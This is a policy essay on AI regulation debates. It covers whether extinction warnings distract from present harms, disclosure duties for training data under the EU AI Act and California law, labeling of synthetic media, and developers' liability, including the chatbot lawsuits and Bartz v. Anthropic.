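In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticizes the editorial. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues more mildly that extreme risks are possible, but that researchers have limited resources and should deal with more urgent harms first.

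In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harm. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

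Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June, although the effect was weaker on a ten-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms.

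| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
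| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Most researchers want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they were testing many hypotheses, and a researcher who makes dozens of comparisons will find some large differences by luck.

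Six of the seven effects are increases, though only the February increase is clearly more than chance. The one decrease, in May, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It would be the best evidence for distraction, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

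Judging by the experiments, a handful of alarming headlines probably doesn't make people care less about biased software or lost jobs. But the experiments can't show what years of such headlines do, or how lawmakers spend their time. Someone filling in a survey can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is more than a survey of the public can establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, is more accurate. It treats the experiments as evidence against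 distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

Extinction may not even compete strongly with present harms for the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. This suggests that campaigners who want voters to demand regulation should talk about present harms, even if they fear extinction more.

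The evidence about politicians is thinner. Hanna and Bender pointed to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments, which they called toothless and thought hinted at theoretical dangers instead of emphasizing real ones. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with Max Tegmark called "The Existential Threat of AI," which Bender and Hanna criticized on their podcast. After the November elections, they complained in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) that voters had rejected new data centers and that leading Democrats had responded by getting closer to the tech industry and "AI safety" advocates.

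These cases show that politicians spend time on extinction, but not that they would otherwise have spent it on wages or data centers. They might have spent it on something other than AI. A warning about extinction might also interest a senator in AI for the first time, and his staff might then learn about biased hiring software. To find out whether the warnings drew attention from present harms, someone would have to compare hearings, bills and agency budgets before and after the spring of 2023, and allow for ChatGPT having made every AI issue more prominent.

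In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute answered the charge of distraction by saying that the two sets of problems are "not mutually exclusive challenges". That is true, but they can still compete for people's time. The reply is more convincing where one measure addresses both. Dori-Hacohen had argued that present systems can make other existential risks worse, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) sets out how short-term harms might do so. For example, if AI-generated propaganda makes it harder for governments to settle a nuclear crisis, then a rule against such propaganda protects voters today and reduces the risk of nuclear war.

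Where the two do compete, someone has to decide which comes first. Lazar and colleagues thought that other risks from AI were as important as extinction and much more urgent. They asked why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it wouldn't do the hard work of handling the AI it already had. Defenders of the extinction statement answer that a society can recover from inequality but not from extinction. They also argue that urgency depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. A town that expects a flood in thirty years has to start building its dam now if the work will take thirty years.

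Both answers are sound, but they don't settle the matter without an estimate of how likely extinction is, and nobody has a reliable one. If the chance is one in twenty, it is hard to see what could matter more, but if it is one in a billion, the wrongly arrested man should come first.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

The argument that extinction talk serves AI companies has become more popular as those companies have grown. Gebru made it in October 2026 in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*. She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei marketed their systems as superintelligent and lobbied for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. She called the result regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its regulators. The writer Richard Seymour offers a simpler motive in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026):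 a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone must also deserve enormous investment.

Some defenders of the extinction statement find it absurd to call the warnings advertising, because no sensible chief executive would promote a product by saying that it might kill the customers. But the warnings have not hurt business, as Jacobin points out, and investors may mainly conclude that the product is powerful. The defenders' argument is stronger for the scientists who signed. Hinton had just left a well-paid job at Google, and he, Bengio and Russell had little to gain from calling their own field's work dangerous.

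The pause letter is a better test because two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec, asked people why they had signed it. They emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most didn't expect an apocalypse. They wanted to persuade developers to slow down, push regulators to act or get the public to pay attention.

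Some signatories barely agreed with the letter and had concerns much like DAIR's. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because he saw it as the first public statement from many tech leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, and he wanted to deal with the present danger. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that Kenyan content moderators were poorly paid and lacked psychological support. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinize a model's training data.

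The interviews have limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, only about a quarter of the people they emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain themselves. The interviews also covered the pause letter, not the extinction statement, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, so they offer little evidence of those executives' motives. But they are good evidence that many people who signed the letter were not trying to help the AI industry. None of the signers who responded wanted to leave AI entirely to the market.

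In the passage from *The AI Con* that Bender and colleagues quote, Bender and Hanna also tie the warnings to the industry by describing "doomers" and "boosters" as two sides of the same coin, because both believe that powerful AI is inevitable. This description fits an executive who warns about AI while building it, but not the pause letter, since there is no point in asking companies to stop something inevitable.

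Lazar and colleagues pose a sharper test of sincerity when they challenge worried executives to shut down their data centers. The usual reply is that a company that stopped alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because companies didn't trust one another to keep it. This explains why a worried executive might carry on, but it doesn't excuse one who also lobbies against a law that would stop every company at once, because such a law would solve that problem.

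The warnings could be true even if the companies profit from them. There is still reason to be suspicious when a company supports a rule that would benefit it, such as a costly license that might keep out small competitors. But each proposal has to be judged separately. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, and it is hard to see how that would serve OpenAI.

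### What remains if a premise fails

Even if lawmakers decided that the critics were wrong and that an AI takeover was a serious possibility, people would still want to know when a photograph was fake, the Kenyan moderators would still need better pay, and a patient harmed by a chatbot would still deserve compensation. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers of the left-wing magazine *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, warns that people on the left who refuse to take AI seriously are leaving the debate to the right.

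The critics' demand that developers disclose their models' architecture would need to change, because publishing the design of a dangerous system would help other people copy it. A lawmaker who feared a takeover might let a regulator see the design but keep it from the public. The demand for testing before release would become more important, as would Lazar and colleagues' question of whether a majority of people want such systems at all. The critics would lose their main reason for rejecting a pause or controls on computing power.

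If concern about extinction does not crowd out other concerns, all of the critics' demands still stand. The Free Press signers could still ask journalists to talk to refugees as well as to Hinton, because refugees know things about border software that he doesn't. But the critics could no longer object to a law just because it dealt with extinction. They would have to show that it was a bad law, or that it took money or staff from something better. That will sometimes be easy, for example if an agency sends all ten of its inspectors to count chips in data centers and has none left to check the software that ranks job applicants.

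## Transparency: disclosing training data and design, and labelling synthetic media

The critics' demands for transparency cover three duties, and a law can impose any of them without the others. Documentation means recording what data went into a system, how it works and how well it performs. Disclosure means showing some of that record to a regulator or the public. Labeling means telling people that a machine generated what they are reading, watching or hearing. A developer could keep perfect records without showing them to anyone, or label every picture its model generates without revealing whose photographs it used for training.

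### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

By 2023 the critics had been working on documentation for years. The AI Now Institute cites three formats, and Bender, Gebru and Mitchell each helped invent at least one. A data statement describes a collection of text, including who wrote or spoke it and in which language variety. A datasheet can describe any dataset, and records why someone collected the data, what it contains and how they obtained it. A model card describes the finished model, including its intended use and how well it works for different groups of people.

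Testing by group matters because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a model finds 95% of cancers in men and 75% in women. If a hospital tests it on equal numbers of men and women with cancer, it will find 85% of the cancers, which may look good enough. The hospital would learn from a model card that the model misses five times as many cancers in women as in men.

In *Oversight of AI*, Mitchell (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee how model cards originated at Google. The company rewarded employees for launching things, which left little time to imagine what might go wrong. A model card was something her team could launch, and it also made developers think about how people would use a model by requiring them to write the uses down.

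Much of her testimony was about measuring data. In 2015, she showed one of her systems photographs of a huge oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because the remarks in its training data were mostly cheerful. Mitchell argued that developers could foresee such failures, but that the industry had no standard way of measuring what is in its data. She wanted the government to fund controlled experiments in which researchers change the training data, compare how the resulting models behave, and repeat this with increasingly large models.

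Mitchell thought the same experiments would help with existential risk, because a model is most likely to activate weapons and lie about it if its training data contains something similar. This is only reassuring if models can't do much that is missing from their data, and she acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether they can. The 2026 proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for example, wasn't in any model's training data. Measuring data should help a developer predict that a model will explain how to build a bomb, but a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a harmless model.

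### What each duty would restrict

| Question | Documentation | Disclosure | Labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers | Developers | Companies that generate synthetic media, people who publish it and platforms that show it |
| What triggers it? | Collecting data, in the critics' version | Usually releasing a system | Showing synthetic content to someone |
| What does it forbid or make costly? | Collecting data without recording where it came from | Releasing a system without the required facts; using data that could bring a lawsuit or a scandal | Passing off synthetic content as real |
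| Who enforces it? | Auditors or regulators who inspect the records | Regulators, with help from anyone who checks the published facts | Regulators and platforms |

None of these duties depends on the size of the model. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, for example, a developer has to post documentation about its training data before making a generative system publicly available to Californians. A company could train a model of any size and use it only in its own offices without having to post this documentation.

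A legislature could require disclosure earlier by making developers describe a training run before starting it, but developers would still only have to file a document. To stop the run, an official would need the power to refuse permission, which would turn the disclosure rule into a licensing requirement.

### How a published fact can change conduct

Disclosure can still restrict conduct indirectly. Suppose a developer has trained a model on a website full of pirated novels. The developer risks little if nobody knows, but if it has to name the website, a novelist can look for her books there and sue, a regulator can investigate, and a journalist can write about it. A developer that expects this may leave the website out of its next dataset. Mitchell made this argument to the senators, saying that transparency stops bad practices before they start.

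Disclosure only works if the developer gives the right details. For instance, many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that comes in dated versions. If a developer names the version, a newspaper can search it for its own articles. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, complained that most developers named Common Crawl but not the version. Some companies, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. A website's owner needs a crawler's name to block it, or to check the server's log to see whether it ignored the block.

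The critics argued in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* that regulators would be uninformed without documentation, but that documentation should be only one step in a broader evaluation.

Publicity also deters only conduct that is illegal or embarrassing. Training a very large model is neither, and a company that announces one is more likely to attract investors than to be sued.

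### How much companies disclose by choice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labor. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues launched it in October 2023, when ten developers averaged 37 points out of 100. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies were most secretive about training data and training compute. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

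The fall is partly due to a harder test. In 2025 the researchers added indicators, raised the standard for several others and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Adding companies can't explain why Meta's and Mistral's own scores fell, but the stricter indicators might explain some of it. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the latest average as 41, still 4 points above 2023, so the average changed little over two years of public argument about AI. The researchers concluded that a company's transparency depends mainly on how much it chooses to care about it, which is a good argument for making some disclosure compulsory.

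### The European summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a form for this summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Large developers have to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by how much they took from each. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, and developers have to name unlicensed private datasets only if the public already knows about them.

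The duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Most large developers waited for the deadline. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every available summary and had found only five by 12 January 2026. In March, Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before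 enforcement began.

The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August. By early December, it listed 80 in *GPAI Training Transparency*, along with 46 models that it thought should have one but apparently didn't. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the threat of fines has probably helped too. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary, and DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published theirs.

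The lab also grades the summaries, using a method that Blankvoort developed with co-authors including Maximilian Gahntz of Mozilla, who had helped write the critics' European brief in 2023. Of the 64 graded summaries, every one from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness. The French company Pleias and the public Swiss model Apertus each received an A+. The researchers behind these grades want more disclosure, and a regulator might be more lenient, but the lab says it based its criteria on the AI Act and the Commission's own notes.

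OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's European release, illustrates the problem. OpenAI disclosed that it used Common Crawl, that its crawler is called GPTBot, and that the training text came to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The form also requires the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI gave only categories, such as "document-hosting and sharing services", so a novelist still can't tell whether it copied from the website that has her books.

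The Commission may still demand better answers. It sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some concern copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), developers have to address twelve topics about their training data, including who owns or supplied the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law makes no exception for small companies but exempts some security, aviation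 and military systems. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

The law requires only a "high-level summary", and companies have disclosed little more than that. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. It includes the statement that the data "may be protected by copyright", which adds little to what writers already knew. It also says that OpenAI began collecting data in about 2018, whereas the company's European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives about March 2013 as the start of the period for crawled data. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in either document. Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California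 Statute* (2026).

Elon Musk's company xAI objects even to this much disclosure. It sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by making it reveal trade secrets.

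On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech. xAI's property claim failed at this stage because the company had not described its secrets specifically enough, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force.

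California argues that it asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to publish. This defense may well win the case, but the more general the descriptions are, the less useful they are. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that AI researchers who support the state argue that secrecy about data can hide illegal material, or training on the questions used to test a model. Nobody could detect either from OpenAI's five-paragraph description.

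Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often doesn't exist. Bender and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2021, when they advised developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document. A developer that kept no records has little ground to complain that the information is missing. But even careful records may not be enough, because a developer can know that it copied a web page without knowing who owns the copyright to a poem on it.

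### Trade secrets and dangerous designs

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's architecture, size, training compute and training data, citing competition and safety. These two concerns call for different limits on disclosure.

The worry about competition mostly concerns data. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. This is plausible, since choosing good data is a large part of making a good model. Mitchell answered that developers can show the details to trusted people who sign a nondisclosure agreement, as companies already do with financial auditors. This protects the secret and still lets an inspector look for illegal images or groups of people missing from the data, though it does less for the novelist.

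Safety worries about disclosure mostly concern architecture. A design alone wouldn't let someone copy a dangerous model, since they would also need the data and the chips. But few people harmed by a model need to see its design, so little would be lost if lawmakers required companies to show it only to regulators. The California and European public summaries don't include architecture, so in this respect they disclose less than the DAIR statement called for.

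### Disclosure in other industries

Governments have long required disclosure from companies that sell shares, handle dangerous chemicals or make cars and food. Meehan (2023), who studies transparency laws, argues in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* that this experience should lower expectations for AI disclosure rules. Many disclosures go unread, and others have the important fact in fine print or confuse readers who lack the background to understand them. Meehan also warns that large firms can cope with such rules while small competitors can't.

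She gives no figures, but AI companies' first summaries support her argument about vagueness. They give less support to her warning about small firms, since Pleias did far better than OpenAI. Pleias may have had less to hide, but it was evidently able to complete the paperwork.

Disclosure works better when readers can easily act on it. A shopper who sees trans fat listed on one packet of biscuits can buy another, and the baker may change the recipe to regain her business. Someone choosing a chatbot can't easily compare two descriptions of "publicly available data", and may care more about which chatbot writes better letters. Meehan therefore wants a funded agency, audits by independent researchers, and financial penalties for companies and their leaders.

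### A training run ten times as large

Suppose a developer plans to use ten times as much compute for its next model as for its last. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so the developer might make the model five times larger and double the text from 15 trillion to 30 trillion tokens. Suppose also that a strict law requires the developer to document its data from the start and to publish its data sources, the model's architecture and the amount of compute used before release.

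The developer would have to change how it collects data. Its staff would record where each batch came from, when they copied it and whether they had a license. It would have to name its crawlers and would lose pages from websites that then blocked them. Its lawyers would read the list of sources before it was published, and might insist on removing a pirated library before training began. If the law also required a model card, the developer would have to test how the model performs for different groups of people.

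Under a disclosure law, a developer could still order the chips, build the data center and start training without asking anyone. The law would not make the developer stop if the model turned out to be good at breaking into computer systems. The developer could even release a model that worked badly for women, as long as it reported this honestly. The AI Act separately requires developers of powerful models to assess and reduce risks, which goes beyond disclosure. On the Act's public summary form, the developer would tick the same box for text as it did for its previous model, "More than 10 trillion tokens", and the form has no box for compute.

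The paperwork would grow with the amount of training data rather than with compute. Making the model five times larger would add almost nothing to it, while doubling the text could double it if the new text came from new sources. The 2021 advice to collect only as much data as the documentation budget covers would come closest to limiting training. If it were law, a developer that could document only 20 trillion tokens would have to stop there, though a rich developer could hire more people to document the rest.

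### Labels for synthetic media

A labeling duty applies to what a model produces, so it has even less effect on training. Mitchell proposed that deployers make the label accessible to the people who see the content, and that platforms flag synthetic content that circulates on them. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also divides the work. Companies whose systems generate synthetic media must mark it so that software can detect it, and those who publish deepfakes must tell the audience. The Act's transparency rules started to apply in August 2026.

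The simplest label is a visible one, such as a line of text across the corner of a picture, but anyone can crop it out. A company can also store a note about the picture's origin in the file, but a screenshot creates a new file without the note. Mitchell wanted the government to support common standards for such notes.

An invisible watermark is part of the content itself. In one method for text, the program uses each word to divide the vocabulary at random into green and red halves, then favors green words when it picks the next one. Anyone who knows the rule can repeat the division and count the green words. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will be green, and rarely more than 120. If 150 are green, a machine almost certainly wrote the text. The test is much weaker for a message of 20 words, and rewriting the text brings the count back toward half.

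If a man copied out a condolence letter from ChatGPT, such a watermark would survive, but the friend who received the letter would not notice it without using a detector. Mitchell told the Senate in 2024 that visible watermarks were quite possible, but that invisible ones that survive alteration were still an open research problem.

Since people can remove labels, a labeling rule mostly restricts those who aren't trying to deceive anyone. The rule is still useful, because many people who share a striking picture don't know it is fake and would leave the label on. But a swindler will remove the label or use a model that never adds one, and his victims may trust the picture more if they have learned to expect labels on fakes. News organizations can partly solve this by attaching proof of origin to real photographs. They have no reason to remove it, since it makes their work more credible.

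Labels also don't help when the harm doesn't depend on deception. If someone makes a pornographic video of a classmate and labels it as synthetic, viewers will know it is fake, but it will still humiliate her.

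## Liability: making builders answer for what their systems do

A right to compensation might help the classmate in that video, whereas a label would not. She could sue the person who made it, and perhaps also the company whose software generated it. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues insisted that a system's builders, not the system itself, are responsible for its output. The summary on DAIR's website instead emphasizes the "people and corporations deploying automated systems". Lawmakers have to decide how much builders and deployers each owe when both contributed to an injury.

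A developer could argue that its AI system did something unpredictable and that the company is therefore not to blame. Since January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used AI from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful, or that something else caused the injury.

### The same injury under three standards

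Suppose a clinic's website uses a chatbot developed by another company. The chatbot misplaces a decimal point, and a patient takes ten times the safe dose of her drug. Whether the developer has to pay for her treatment depends on the legal standard.

Under negligence, a company owes compensation if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the injury. Under strict liability, it owes compensation for injuries it causes even if it was careful. Courts have long applied this standard to activities such as blasting with dynamite. Product liability, the law on defective goods, falls in between. A maker can be liable despite taking care, but the injured person has to show that the product was defective. In many American states, proving a design defect requires showing that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, so these cases can closely resemble negligence cases.

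| Standard | What the patient must prove | A possible defense |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and this injured her | It tested the chatbot as well as any competent company would |
| Product liability | The chatbot was defective, and the defect injured her | No safer design was practical |
| Strict liability without a defect | The chatbot's answer injured her | She would have taken that dose anyway |

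Suppose the developer tested the chatbot on 10,000 questions about doses and fixed every error it found, but none of them was about this drug. Under negligence, the developer would probably win. Under product liability, the patient could argue that a simple check against a published dosage table would have caught the mistake, and that a medical chatbot without such a check is defective. Under strict liability, which the Future of Life Institute wanted for general-purpose systems in 2023, she would only have to show that the answer injured her. She could also sue the clinic for negligence if its staff put the chatbot online without trying it.

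### Disclaimers

*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* opposed an exception in the draft AI Act that could let developers avoid liability by telling customers not to use a model for certain purposes. For example, a developer whose manual rules out medical advice might try to leave a clinic that used the model for it solely liable. The paper called it "entirely misplaced" to make deployers wholly liable for data and design choices that only the developer controls.

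Their objection is most convincing when the developer profits from a use its disclaimer excludes. A developer that sells access to hundreds of clinics can hardly claim that it didn't expect medical use. But some disclaimers contain useful information. A developer that has never tested its model on drug doses should tell the clinic so, and a clinic that ignores the warning is more to blame than one that never received it. A court can take the warning into account without accepting it as a complete defense.

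The AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023) describes how American law divides responsibility for medicines. Drug makers are liable if they fail in their duties to test a drug and warn about its effects, but not if a doctor prescribes it negligently or a patient misuses it. A similar rule for AI would hold a developer responsible if its chatbot misplaced a decimal point, and a clinic responsible if it used a chatbot that the developer had warned was unsuitable.

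Disclaimers have already helped OpenAI in court. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a review of such cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the statements as fact. It also found that OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors showed it was not negligent. The ruling makes sense for defamation, where the harm depends on someone believing the falsehood, and the journalist hadn't believed it. The same reasoning would make less sense for the patient, who trusted the clinic chatbot's answer.

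### Section 230

Developers in the United States may have another defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a stranger on a health forum recommends a deadly dose, a patient harmed by it can sue the stranger but generally not the forum.

It is unclear who "provided" a chatbot's answer. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* reports that critics say ChatGPT writes its own text, while developers could reply that it works more like a search engine because it draws on vast amounts of existing information. The critics have the better argument in the patient's case, since no person wrote the sentence that led to her injury. The developers' argument is stronger when a chatbot accurately repeats a forum post and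 names its source.

The AI Now Institute wanted policymakers to clarify the limits of Section 230 and to support injured people in court. It noted that the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 had said it should not protect generative AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in June 2023 to deny generative AI that protection, but the bill did not pass.

So far, the question has mattered less than the critics feared. Quinn Emanuel found that courts were deciding chatbot cases under ordinary rules on negligence, defective products and defamation, often without discussing Section 230. Section 230 still protects companies that pass on other people's material. A federal judge in California relied on it to dismiss a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's store, though the plaintiffs could amend their claims, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering'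 App Scams, For Now*.

### Chatbots in court

Megan Garcia's lawsuit has done the most to establish that a chatbot can be a product. Her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued Google and Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024. She argued that they should be strictly liable for harm minors suffer from "their foreseeable use of such products", according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

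Character Technologies replied that product liability doesn't apply to software because software is not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, the court rejected this argument and let Garcia's claim of defective design go ahead, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. The court limited the claim to defects in the app, not the ideas it expressed. Garcia could therefore object that the app didn't check its users' ages, but not simply that a character had said something cruel.

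The ruling also supports the critics' view that responsibility should extend to the original developer. Garcia alleged that Character Technologies built the app on technology Google had contributed. The court held that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. By the same reasoning, a company whose model runs inside a clinic's chatbot could be liable for a defect in the model.

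Free speech is a serious objection to such claims. American courts have refused for decades to hold publishers liable for dangerous ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. The free speech group FIRE complains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the issue only a cursory analysis before declining to treat the chatbot's output as speech. If a chatbot's advice has the same protection as a book's, the patient with the wrong dose may lose too. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can ask a patient about his symptoms and adapt its advice to him, so a court could reasonably expect more care from the company that makes it than from a publisher.

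No higher court resolved the issue, because the parties settled in January 2026. The companies didn't disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Other judges don't have to follow the ruling. In earlier social media litigation, a California judge held that the platforms were not products, although she allowed negligence claims.

Most of the suits against OpenAI are also in California. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued the company there in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, it will help them show that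 a safer design was practical.

OpenAI mainly disputed causation. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. Even under strict liability, his parents would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to his death.

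In July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge that about two dozen cases against OpenAI and Microsoft could become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December, the court was handling 33 such cases together (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). This lets the families share the cost of lawyers and experts, but the litigation could still last for years.

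State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, with alleged harms ranging from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. Such suits can cover people who would never sue for themselves, and a state can usually win a case about deceptive advertising without proving that the product caused a particular death.

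### The price of pirated books

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, which led to the largest payment in any of these disputes, was about how a company collected data rather than a chatbot's answers. Three writers sued Anthropic for copying books from pirate websites. Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies may train models on books they have bought but may not build a library from pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book.

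The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The company told the court that it had not used them to train any language model it released commercially. The authors gave up only their claims over copying up to 25 August 2025, and they can still sue if a model reproduces their work.

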